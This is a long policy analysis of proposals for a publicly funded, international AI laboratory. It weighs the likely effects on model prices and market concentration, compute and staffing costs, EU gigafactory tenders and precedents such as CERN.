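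Something like the example has already happened. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks model prices from 2020 to 2026. At the end of 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost $15 per million input tokens, almost 19 times as much as ordinary models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at $0.55, and the premium disappeared. One quarter later the premium returned, with newer models priced at $10, 23 times as much as ordinary ones. Over the whole period, prices for cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models had almost no steady trend. This is roughly what one would expect if companies can charge for little besides their lead. The paper uses only 62 price points, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the pattern.

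The market also became less concentrated. Du calculates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the result "moderately concentrated". That label uses an older threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated.

### When only some customers leave

The example assumes that all users value the models alike. They don't, and the difference can reverse the result.

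Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, studied what happened when 146 of Chile's 344 counties opened public pharmacies between 2015 and 2018. The three largest private chains had about 80% of private sales and had been caught fixing prices. The public pharmacies charged about a third of private prices for the same drugs, but they were further away, stocked less and had longer waits. After eighteen months, they had taken 4% of private pharmacies' sales, and private prices had risen by 1%.

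Atal and colleagues attribute the rise to the customers who cared most about price switching to the public pharmacies, which let the private ones charge a little more to those who cared least. The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a private firm has 60 casual users who value its model at $5 and 40 demanding users who value it at $10, and serving each user costs $1. The firm makes a profit of $400 if it charges everyone $5, and $360 if it charges $10 and loses the casual users, so it charges $5. Suppose a public model is then offered at $1 that suits the casual users but is useless to the demanding ones. Once the casual users leave, the firm has no reason to keep its price at $5, and the demanding users pay $10.

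Chile is one case, and Atal and colleagues note that most earlier research, on subjects as varied as state milk shops in Mexico and government banks in Brazil, found that private prices fell. Even in Chile, they estimate that public pharmacies in every county would cut the nation's drug spending by 1.6%, slightly more than the pharmacies would cost, though ignoring the rise in private prices would overstate the saving by 64%. AI has some of the features that caused trouble in Chile. In Du's figures, cheap models compete hard on price while flagship models hardly do, so a modest public model would mostly attract customers who already have plenty of choice.

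Private firms might also prefer the public service to be bad. *Luck Out or Outpay?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, models a public option with limited capacity. Buyers who value the service most pay for a private version, and everyone else queues for the public one with no guarantee of getting it. A private seller gains if the public queue gets worse. When there are several private firms, each has less reason to sabotage the public option, because it would do the work itself but share the benefit with its rivals. A public AI service that ran short of chips would create a similar queue, and the companies best able to outbid it for chips would profit from the shortage.

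### Cheaper AI, fewer companies

Users want lower prices, but private developers have to recover their training costs from the margin. The table reuses the first example, assuming that a private firm spends $6 billion on training.

| Public model | Highest private price | Private margin | Sales needed to recover $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $9 | 0.67 billion units |
| Worth $3, sold at $1 | $8 | $7 | 0.86 billion units |
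| Worth $7, sold at $4 | $7 | $6 | 1 billion units |
| Worth $7, sold at $1 | $4 | $3 | 2 billion units |

In a market of 3 billion units, four private firms could cover their costs at a $9 margin, but only one could at a $3 margin. So a project meant to break an oligopoly could leave a single private company at the frontier, with a government laboratory just behind it.

Poyago-Theotoky shows theoretically that private firms end up producing nothing if they make the same product as a public firm at the same constant cost and the public firm aims at general welfare. If there is also a small fixed cost, a single public firm serves everybody. *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* notes that models in which private firms survive usually assume that the public firm is less efficient or that each extra unit costs more to make than the last. It avoids both assumptions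 by changing the definition of welfare so that it also depends on how the gains are distributed. In the AI example, private firms stay in business because the public model is inferior.

The effect would probably be milder in practice, partly because four equally good private firms would be unlikely to go on charging $10 when each could gain by undercutting the others. Lockwood, criticising a paper in favour of public AI, asks how anyone can see "little competition" in such a fierce race. If competition has already brought the price down to $5, a public model that caps it at $4 does less good and less damage.

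Lower prices also increase use. A firm whose profit per unit falls by two thirds earns the same total profit if it sells three times as much, which is modest growth for this industry. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American laboratories' share of that traffic fell sharply, but use of their closed models still grew almost fortyfold.

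The public model does not weaken the incentive to improve as much as the table might suggest. A firm that makes its model worth $11 instead of $10 can charge a dollar more whether or not a public rival exists. The danger is that a smaller total margin could keep firms from competing at the frontier at all. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, already questions whether the leading laboratories will ever make a lasting profit.

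Governments have some control over how many private firms survive, because they can set the price of the public service. The third and fourth rows of the table describe the same public model, but in the third row its price recovers the training cost, and three private firms could survive alongside it instead of one. The usual promise of AI "at cost" therefore settles a question of market structure that nobody has discussed.

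### Access that no company can withdraw

A hospital or an army cares less about a model's price than about whether it will still work tomorrow. The suspension of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 showed that customers can lose access overnight because of an order addressed to someone else. A customer that has downloaded the weights cannot be cut off this way. *Airbus for AI* proposes that each country's national body own its adapted model and run it at home, so that neither a company nor a foreign government could switch it off remotely.

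This mechanism does the most to reduce dependence on one country, but it protects only what a member already has. A member keeps its copy of the weights, but new versions depend on the project's survival and a supply of chips. Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so, as Brookings notes, remains exposed to American jurisdiction. If new chips were banned, existing models would still work but would slowly become obsolete as the frontier advanced.

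### Trained people and published methods

A company that wants to enter the market needs people who have trained a large model before, and most of them now work for the incumbents. A public project would give more people that experience and could publish its methods, along with the kinds of failures that companies keep to themselves.

This kind of knowledge can apparently replace a good deal of money. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost about $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.4 million. The two companies paid about the same for each operation, but OpenAI needed roughly 115 times as many, a difference Du attributes to the design of DeepSeek's model. The comparison makes DeepSeek-V3 look cheaper than it was, since its figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and the two models were hardly the same product. Still, even a small part of that saving would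 make it much easier for others to enter the field.

Knowledge also spreads to the leading companies, which can read the same papers, have more chips to use them on, and can hire the researchers. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo AI, a Finnish company that received time on publicly funded supercomputers before the American chip designer AMD bought it in 2024. Spreading knowledge has the least evidence behind it of all the mechanisms. It might increase the number of firms able to compete, but it doesn't change who owns the compute.

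### Bargaining power

Chile's public pharmacies were cheap partly because a state agency combined their orders with those of public hospitals and clinics and negotiated with manufacturers for all of them. Members of a shared public project could buy AI services or chips the same way. They would also have the public model as an alternative to private ones. In the price example, a government that could run the public model would refuse to pay more than $4 for the private one, even if it never used the public one.

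In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues against a very different bargain, in which Europe offers the large cloud companies energy and planning incentives in return for access to the best models. Caffarra rejects the idea that access is worth almost any concession. On this view, the main benefit of a public model may be that governments no longer feel they have to make such offers.

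Joint bargaining works poorly for chips because buyers get discounts by threatening to go elsewhere, and there is almost no alternative to TSMC. Brookings suggests that bridge powers buy accelerators jointly and keep strategic stocks of them. This would help them through a supply interruption but would not give them much say over the price, since the cloud companies order far more. Bargaining power can improve the members' terms without changing any firm's market share, and countries outside the group get nothing from it.

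### Do free Chinese models already do this?

Free open-weight models already provide much of what a public rival would offer. If a Chinese open-weight model worth $7 costs $1 to run, the private price in the example is already $4. A public model also worth $7 would not change that price, and one worth $8 would lower it by only $1. A new project should therefore be compared with the best free model, which is only months behind the frontier. Brookings accepts that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the world already has good-enough open models.

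One reply is that the free releases may stop. Chinese companies may also raise their prices. DeepSeek had undercut its rivals by more than 90%, but Moonshot charged about half as much for Kimi K3 as OpenAI did for Kimi's closest rival, GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga finds that running a standard set of tests on Kimi cost only 29% less, because it uses more tokens per answer.

Others reply that some customers cannot use a Chinese model at any price. Australia, for instance, barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025. A country can keep its data out of China by running the model's weights on its own computers, but it still has to trust how the model was trained, and it has nobody to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

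These replies make a public model look like insurance, which can be worth buying even if nobody ever claims on it. But they also suggest a cheaper policy. The price cap in the example needs a decent model and somebody to run it at cost, and governments could run an existing model without training their own. Tan and colleagues propose starting this way, by serving existing open models with about ten people, three months and $150,000 worth of computing. That would achieve a good part of the effect on prices as long as free models keep coming out, but governments would have no control over what the next model is like or whether anyone releases one.

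### Who ends up with the money?

A free model makes everything that people need alongside it more valuable. In the first example, serving costs $1 both before and after the public model arrives, while the price falls from $10 to $4. The model developer's margin shrinks by two thirds, but if use triples, the companies that rent out computers and sell chips do three times as much business. Taboga finds a similar pattern in the history of open-source software, where firms that controlled distribution or infrastructure generally profited from free programs. Nvidia's share price fell 17% when DeepSeek R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, but its quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. R1 caused little of that growth, but it plainly did Nvidia no lasting harm.

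A project that gives models away could shift power from developers to chip and cloud companies, whose markets are already more concentrated. Public data centres would keep some cloud revenue from going to private companies, but a large part of any public budget would still go to the same chip suppliers.

The other worry is that a public project would crowd out private developers, especially smaller ones. By the day after Kimi K3's release, shares in two rival Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, had fallen 35% and 17% in two days, while Google's parent, Alphabet, lost 6.5%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets that week, but the pattern makes sense because Alphabet can make money from search, phones and cloud services, whereas a small laboratory has little to sell except its model. A free public model would presumably hurt companies like Mistral and Cohere more than Google.

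Tan and colleagues would bring such firms into the project as its national bodies. This would protect the firms by turning competitors into partners, but it would also create a new group of insiders. *Airbus for AI* lists several ways this can go wrong: exclusive contracts lock in a handful of providers, governments favour their own companies, and regulators come to serve the firms they supervise. It recommends avoiding permanent national quotas, publishing cost data, and setting clear milestones, with a planned shutdown if the company fails to deliver. The shutdown is the most important safeguard and probably the hardest to use, because by then every member would have jobs, data centres and a national champion that depend on the project.

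## Could a public project keep up with the leading companies?

A public model can restrain prices, or protect its users from losing access to foreign models, only if it is good enough to use. A group of rich countries could probably train one model close to the frontier. Training a new one every few months is much harder, and no public project so far has had close to the resources needed to try.

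### The case for pooling

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, make the most serious case for optimism. They argue that a partnership of bridge powers could combine enough compute, talent and data to build frontier models.

Training is a fixed cost, so several countries can share it and then each run the model for its own people. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a memo summary on the OECD's AI policy site, compares this to writing a book together and printing it separately. The memo covers only the computers for training, and members would decide how to run the model for their users.

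The partnership would start with the computers its members have or have ordered. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, France expects a similarly ambitious machine called Alice Recoque, and the EU plans several much larger "gigafactories". Most of the work would happen at a few core sites, because researchers are more productive together and chips train models faster side by side.

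Salaries, large computers and a public purpose would attract researchers, including some who dislike the secrecy of the big laboratories. Members would also share the cost of expert-labelled data, and could add industrial and government datasets that no company has.

The partnership would run many small, exploratory projects and a few large training runs rather than try to outspend the Americans, in the hope that some new method would make up for its smaller budget. Juijn and colleagues go further and advise Europe not to compete within the current way of building AI at all. They want three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One would combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, another would build systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and a third would study what happens inside existing models. They argue that companies mostly copy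 each other, so a public laboratory can take the risks that companies avoid.

Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned computers are likely to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that staying at the frontier would probably take "significantly more investments".

### What the frontier costs

The memo projects two costs: the most expensive single training run of each year and the most expensive computer cluster.

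| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Both rows come from a simple extrapolation. The starting points are Epoch AI's estimates for two xAI models: $480 million to train Grok 4, and $3 billion for the hardware behind Grok 3. Training costs for the largest models grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024, and hardware costs for the largest clusters grew 1.9 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Three more years at those rates give

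0.48 × 2.4³ = 6.6 and 3 × 1.9³ = 20.6.

The results depend heavily on the growth rate. The 2028 run would cost $3.8 billion if training costs only doubled each year, and $13 billion if they tripled. The memo lists much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. The memo also repeats Epoch AI's warning that the method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations".

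These prices also cover only one training run and one cluster, and a leading laboratory may need several of each in a year. The training figure leaves out salaries, and the cluster figure leaves out the building and its power supply.

Juijn and colleagues priced a whole organisation instead. Their €30–35 billion would have paid for the first three years of a European laboratory, with this central estimate:

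| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The two sets of figures are more consistent than they seem. Juijn and colleagues proposed spreading the chips over at most five campuses, so the hardware at each would have cost about €3.6 billion, somewhat less than the memo's leading cluster for 2026. Each superchip contains two processors, and each processor does the work of roughly two and a half H100s. The laboratory would therefore have had the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, close to the 1.2 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

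But the €30–35 billion estimate dates from 2024, and such prices soon go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations repeated it unchanged in 2025. If hardware for a competitive laboratory becomes 1.9 times as expensive each year, as the memo assumes for clusters, the €18 billion for chips and connections would rise to €65 billion for a laboratory that opens in 2028.

New evidence from a leading company, however, suggests that a public project could keep up, at least in the training run itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

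That amount of computing is within reach of a government. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are of about that class, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10 million seconds,

or four months. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. One German public supercomputer could therefore, in principle, carry out a training run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models.

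It could not have produced those models, though. The nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about seventy such runs. Most of that money presumably goes on serving customers and experiments. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer that does not know the latest methods needs far more than 10²⁶ operations to get the same result, or has to rediscover the methods through its own experiments.

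The memo's projections therefore probably overstate the cost of one good model and understate the cost of a laboratory that can keep making them. They also make hardware look like the main obstacle. If methods matter more than hardware, the people who know those methods do too, but staff account for only 14% of Juijn and colleagues' budget.

### How much is there to pool?

According to the memo's chart, the G7 countries other than the United States together have the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, about 7% of the American total. South Korea, the Netherlands and other possible members would raise the figure, and the underlying list is missing many clusters around the world. But the 79,000 also include chips that a partnership could not use. The count is by location, so it can include machines owned by private firms, some of them American. Abecassis and colleagues say the partnership should avoid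 foreign-owned compute as far as possible.

Chips spread across six countries are also less useful for training than the same number in one place, because they have to exchange data constantly. Juijn and colleagues conclude that spreading the hardware across all participating countries would waste public money. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a federated learning project between France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates. Federated learning would help with sensitive data, but it has not yet been shown to work at anything near the scale of a frontier model.

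The talent figure is even weaker evidence. Abecassis and colleagues took the hundred most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar, and counted 87 who either work outside the United States and China or come from outside them. A French researcher who has worked in California for twenty years would count, and so would an Iranian, whose country would presumably not be a member. The figure shows that many leading researchers come from other countries, but not how many would go back.

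Of the AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe, 71% stay to work there and more than 13% leave for the United States, according to figures that Juijn and colleagues cite. They suspect that the very best leave more often, because companies like Google DeepMind offer them millions of dollars in shares.

The memo says both that open models lag the frontier by three months and that they lag by more than six. Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is closer to the lower figure, which weakens the case for building a shared model at all. If open models are only four months behind, the partnership's model must be less than four months behind to give members something they could not download for free. The lag could widen if governments stop the free releases, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, but the case for the project would then depend on a forecast about other countries' policies.

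### What public projects have built

Several public or partly public efforts have trained large models or are preparing to. Some are more international than others, and none has been at the frontier.

| Effort | Who is behind it | Scale | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Over 1,000 researchers from many countries, on a French public computer | 176 billion parameters; 384 chips | Finished in July 2022, about level in size with GPT-3 from 2020 |
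| Apertus | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion parameters; up to 4,096 chips | Released in September 2025, roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 from 2024 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European organisations | €37.4 million | Runs until early 2028 |
| EUROPA | Consortium led by the Italian company Domyn | Over 400 billion parameters planned | Won an EU competition in June 2026 |
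| South Korea's sovereign models | Competing national consortia with state support | Several large models | Behind the best American and Chinese models |
| Noetra | Japanese state programme with 44 investors | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned | First major model due around fiscal year 2028 |

(The number of parameters is essentially the number of model weights.)

BLOOM is the closest precedent for an international project that releases its model openly. Its researchers, most of them volunteers, received computing time worth about €3 million and produced a model that handled 46 languages. It had as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it arrived two years later and did worse in English. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a month after BLOOM's training ended, and outside estimates put its compute at about fifty times BLOOM's.

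Apertus was a more professional effort, with about sixteen times BLOOM's compute. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for every token of text, and Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta had used almost exactly the same amount of computation for the Llama 3 model of the same size, sixteen months earlier. The Swiss team got a broadly similar result, so its methods were probably about as good as Meta's in 2024. It also accepted limits that Meta did not, such as publishing its training data and respecting websites that had opted out. But Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ is sixteen times higher than what either team used, and methods have improved since 2024.

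OpenEuroLLM has less than €2 million for each participant. Juijn and colleagues had already criticized another European language project, saying it was unrealistic to build competitive models with under €100 million divided among sixteen participants. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget would pay for renting the chips for about a third of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, with nothing left for salaries.

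The EU's most ambitious attempt to train a model is now EUROPA. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the consortium will train an open model in all 24 official EU languages that will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". Domyn, a member of the consortium, has some relevant experience from earlier models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The consortium won up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, for one year.

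JUPITER has 24,000 chips, and Juijn and colleagues counted 32,000 in the partnership's older machines, so 2.5% of the combined 56,000 is roughly 1,400. If all of these were as fast as an H100, which most of the older ones are not, they could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Machines added since then would raise the figure. The estimate is nearly three times what Apertus used, and enough for a respectable model if the consortium uses it well, but it is still under a fifth of Kaplan's ceiling, with no separate allowance for experiments. The competition's headline requirement of 400 billion parameters also encourages people to judge a model by its size, which is a mistake.

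South Korea has done best relative to its resources. Its science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts eight notable models from the country in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and four more from Korean consortia in the first half of 2026. The government funds several teams and drops the weaker ones after each round of evaluation, which at least initially spreads resources out instead of pooling them. The Korean results suggest that a medium-sized country can get reasonably close to the frontier alone, which weakens the claim that only a multinational project could do it. But Brookings judges that the Korean models are "not on par" with the best.

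Japan's Noetra will have far more hardware than any earlier public model had. If each Rubin chip does the work of five H100s, which is a cautious guess, the cluster will equal almost 140,000 H100s. That is more than the memo's chart shows for the whole G7 outside the United States, but only about 8% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Noetra plans a model that combines text, images and other inputs around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, rather than a general chatbot.

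Neither of the two EU programmes that sound most like a CERN for AI has set out to build a large model itself. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, began in November 2025 as a pilot with €107 million, about a third of one per cent of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* had urged the Commission to make RAISE a central laboratory with its own researchers and large computers. Two board members of the research network CAIRNE wrote in Science|Business that the Commission has so far set up largely a bundle of research grants for AI in science.

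The Frontier AI Initiative, which the European Commission announced in October 2025, is still mostly at the consultation stage. *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists activities including expert forums, coordination of research funding and links between existing supercomputers. The Commission has published the forum's findings, and its AI Office is now deciding which recommendations to act on first. The plan is to support new developers until "private capital can take over", an aim the Centre for Future Generations considers justified. If that works, Europe will get new companies, which may be useful, but not the public laboratory that LAION had in mind.

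A separate programme at Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, aims for at least three European frontier laboratories. Europe therefore has at least five efforts to build or foster advanced models, not counting national champions such as Mistral, and each has a fraction of the money it would need.

### The gigafactories

All of these efforts could use more chips, which the EU hopes to provide through its planned gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues relied on having five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. At the start of December 2026, the EU had not yet chosen who would build the first.

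The Commission opened a tender for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026, with bids due by 12 November. In October, after receiving no offers, it moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The deadlines for both parts of the tender have since moved again. Bids for the larger sites are now due by 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Bids for the smaller sites are due by 4 February 2027, because some governments have not finished the budget procedures they need before they can commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

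The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts tend to wait. Companies and governments had shown plenty of interest in a preliminary round, when 76 respondents told the European Commission that they expected to buy at least three million processors in total. But those responses didn't commit anyone to buying, and the delay over national budgets is real.

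The planned sites are also smaller than the memo assumed. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* sets out the minimum sizes:

| | Sites | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sites | Up to 4 | 25,000 processors | 75,000 processors |
| Larger sites | Up to 3 | 40,000 processors | 100,000 processors |

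If all seven gigafactories go ahead at the minimum size, Europe gets 220,000 processors at first and 600,000 later. SpaceXAI alone was using close to 600,000 at the end of 2025, measured in H100s. Operators have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start work, so the first sites should open around the middle of 2028, the date given in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Europe would reach the larger figure after that.

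A public project could not use most of this capacity. Private consortia will build and own the sites, and governments will buy computing time from them in advance. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that the participating countries must at least match them. If the countries only match the EU's money, the public may get about a third of the machine, which universities, public agencies and small companies would share. Operators may sign up the large American cloud companies as anchor customers for the rest, and those companies' services need not meet the sovereignty conditions that otherwise apply.

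Only part of the public money is certain. The tender advertises up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states, which Brookings notes is half of what the Commission hoped in February 2025 to raise for gigafactories. Open Future finds that the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share. The other €4 billion depends on the next seven-year EU budget, which governments have not yet agreed.

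The gigafactories may still be worth building for European companies and scientists. But they could support a frontier model only if governments reserved a large block of public time at one or two sites for a single project, which none has decided to do. The Centre for Future Generations suggested reserving time this way for RAISE. It also sensibly suggested that researchers avoid the delay by starting on smaller public machines and rented chips, then moving to the gigafactories when they open.

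### A target that keeps moving

Suppose the project does get started and has a steady budget. If the leading training run costs 2.4 times as much every year, and the leader spends *k* times as much on a run as the public project does, then the project is spending what the leader spent

ln *k* ÷ ln 2.4 years ago.

A project with half the leader's budget would be about ten months behind, and one with a tenth would be more than two and a half years behind. To keep the gap from growing, the project would have to multiply its spending by 2.4 every year, as the leader does. If its budget stayed flat, it would fall another year behind every year.

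This exaggerates the gap in quality, because methods spread and Kaplan's figures suggest that spending on the final run matters less than people thought. But it describes the budget problem fairly. A company whose new model sells can raise billions for the next one within months. A public laboratory has to ask its members for money, and the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time.

Supporters of a public project usually cite DeepSeek as evidence that it could keep up. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations cited the "relatively poorly-resourced" Chinese company as a reason not to be defeatist, and Abecassis and colleagues use it to argue that clever design can replace scale. But in its later submission on RAISE, the Centre wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency gains still required billions of dollars, comparable to what Western laboratories invest. The later account is more convincing.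 DeepSeek shows that a well-funded follower with excellent engineers can get close to the leading companies, which is encouraging for a project with €30 billion but much less so for one with €37 million.

Hiring the engineers may be harder than raising the billions. Juijn and colleagues budgeted an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, which is probably too little for the most sought-after researchers and far more than governments normally pay anyone. Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to be legally separate from the Commission, partly so that it can pay competitive wages. Governments have exempted other bodies from their pay scales, but voters might not accept this for several thousand people. Some researchers would surely take a pay cut for a public mission, but the project would need them to arrive together and stay for several model generations.

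Slow public procurement is a further handicap. The Commission took almost eighteen months to open a tender after announcing the gigafactory money, and the first site will open more than three years after the announcement if the timetable holds. By then, the chips in a bidder's original plan will be at least one generation old. Governments could avoid some of this by renting computers. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting for the early stages, but they want the partnership to own its machines in the long run because a foreign supplier could cut it off.

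Brookings sees national rivalry as Europe's deeper problem. Member states compete over where the computers will go, whose company will lead, and who gets the jobs. The same governments would have to agree to a shared project meant to end this rivalry, and each would want something in return. The gigafactory tender already reflects these competing interests. Eighteen countries have signed up to buy computing time, and the tender allows for up to seven sites, though one or two would serve a frontier model better.

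### Should the project aim at industry instead?

Brookings concludes that mid-sized countries should stop trying to match the leaders in general-purpose AI and concentrate on industrial AI, the software that runs robots, factories, power grids, hospitals and railways. American companies are less entrenched there, and Japan, South Korea and Europe have machines, engineers and decades of factory data. The countries would still share some large training runs, but would adapt an American or Chinese model wherever that was safe and cheap.

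Even industrial robotics is a difficult market. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore narrows the target further, to critical systems whose buyers care who controls the software and will pay extra for a trusted supplier. It expects the effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the likely public sources amount to tens of billions. To close the gap, governments would promise to buy the results. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so a small part of this spending could give developers more income than any new fund.

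The Centre for Future Generations takes nearly the opposite view. It blames Europe's weakness partly on its habit of building AI for one sector at a time, while general-purpose models overtake specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing patients. Juijn and colleagues similarly note that large multilingual models have repeatedly beaten smaller ones built for a single language.

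The disagreement is about whether general-purpose models will take over industrial AI as they took over translation. Models learned to translate from text that anyone could collect from the internet. Data from inside a turbine plant or a hospital isn't online, and its owners can decide who trains on it. That gives industrial AI a better chance of staying separate, at least for some years. Brookings's target also suits a project that cannot double its budget every year, because customers in these industries value reliability and change their equipment slowly.

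The industrial project would do much less about the concentration of frontier AI, the problem that started the debate. A consortium that made excellent control software for railways, for example, would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as dominant in general-purpose AI as before. The project could satisfy governments that want independence in a few critical systems, but not LAION's supporters.

### If it stays a year behind

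The project's effect on prices would mostly disappear, because free open-weight models have lately been less than a year behind the leading companies' models. The effect would return only if the free releases stopped, or for customers that cannot use a Chinese model, such as some governments and hospitals.

How much a one-year lag matters also depends on what the model is used for. It would make little difference to a tax office sorting letters or a school preparing lesson plans. But a government defending its networks would be at a disadvantage immediately, because attackers could download a free model that was better at hacking than the government's own. Scientific researchers would also be at a disadvantage wherever a rival with a newer model could get to the result first.

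Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that misses the frontier would train people, collect good datasets, make government better at using AI, and leave behind computers that others could use. Juijn and colleagues add that the project could rent out its chips if the models failed. It would have no trouble finding customers now, but chips lose value quickly and the shortage may not last. However, the memo concludes that only models that compete with the frontier would make the members less vulnerable to the leading countries.

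That seems too strict. Even a year-old model would be useful during a cut-off, and a team that had trained one could catch up faster in an emergency than a project that still had to hire its staff. "Reserve capability" would be a fairer description.

The value of the reserve depends on how fast AI improves. If progress slows, being a year behind will matter less, and the project may catch up without extraordinary spending. If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders could gain more in one year than they used to in several, and the project would be unable to build the newest models when it needed them most. Supporters who expect this acceleration have the strongest reasons to want a public project, but if they are right, a modest one is least likely to be enough.

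## What do earlier international projects show?

Governments have built technology together many times, and five cases are relevant to the plans for AI. The proposal is named after CERN. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, Airbus makes airliners, ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, and the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA.

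| Project | What the members pooled | Who controlled it | Agreement or launch to first result | Private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money for shared machines | Member states, one vote each | 1952 to 1957 | None |
| ITER | Mostly finished components | Seven members | 2006 to 2034 (planned) | Multiplied while it was late |
| Airbus | Factories, engineers and state loans | The partner companies | 1967 to 1974 | Three American firms became one |
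| Intelsat | Capital for satellites | The United States, then a broader group | 1964 to 1965 | Had little access until the 1980s |
| Human Genome Project | Sequencing work and data | Public funders and the large laboratories | 1990 to 2001 | Celera stopped sequencing in 2001 |

### CERN had nothing to sell

The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint European laboratory in December 1949, and twelve states had ratified the convention establishing CERN by late 1954. Seifert, who supports a CERN for AI and drew on published histories, gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who wanted a laboratory free of military work. The United States helped behind the scenes, in Seifert's account because a laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert admits that parts of this account are inference, but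 the convention does limit CERN to fundamental research and rule out military work.

CERN's members contribute according to their national income and the programmes they join, and no country is guaranteed a share of the contracts. In the early years, members agreed that their payments would rise automatically. Several mothballed their own particle-physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN, according to Frazier. Each member has one vote regardless of what it pays, though the council usually reaches a consensus.

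The United States tried to match CERN alone by planning a $5 billion collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. CERN was preparing a similar collider for nearly an eighth of the price, partly because it already had a tunnel. This is good evidence for pooling resources, since even the richest country decided it could not justify the cost by itself.

CERN has also shared its results about as widely as possible. Its most commercially valuable invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product. CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993 so that anyone could build on it, and companies in California made the most money from it.

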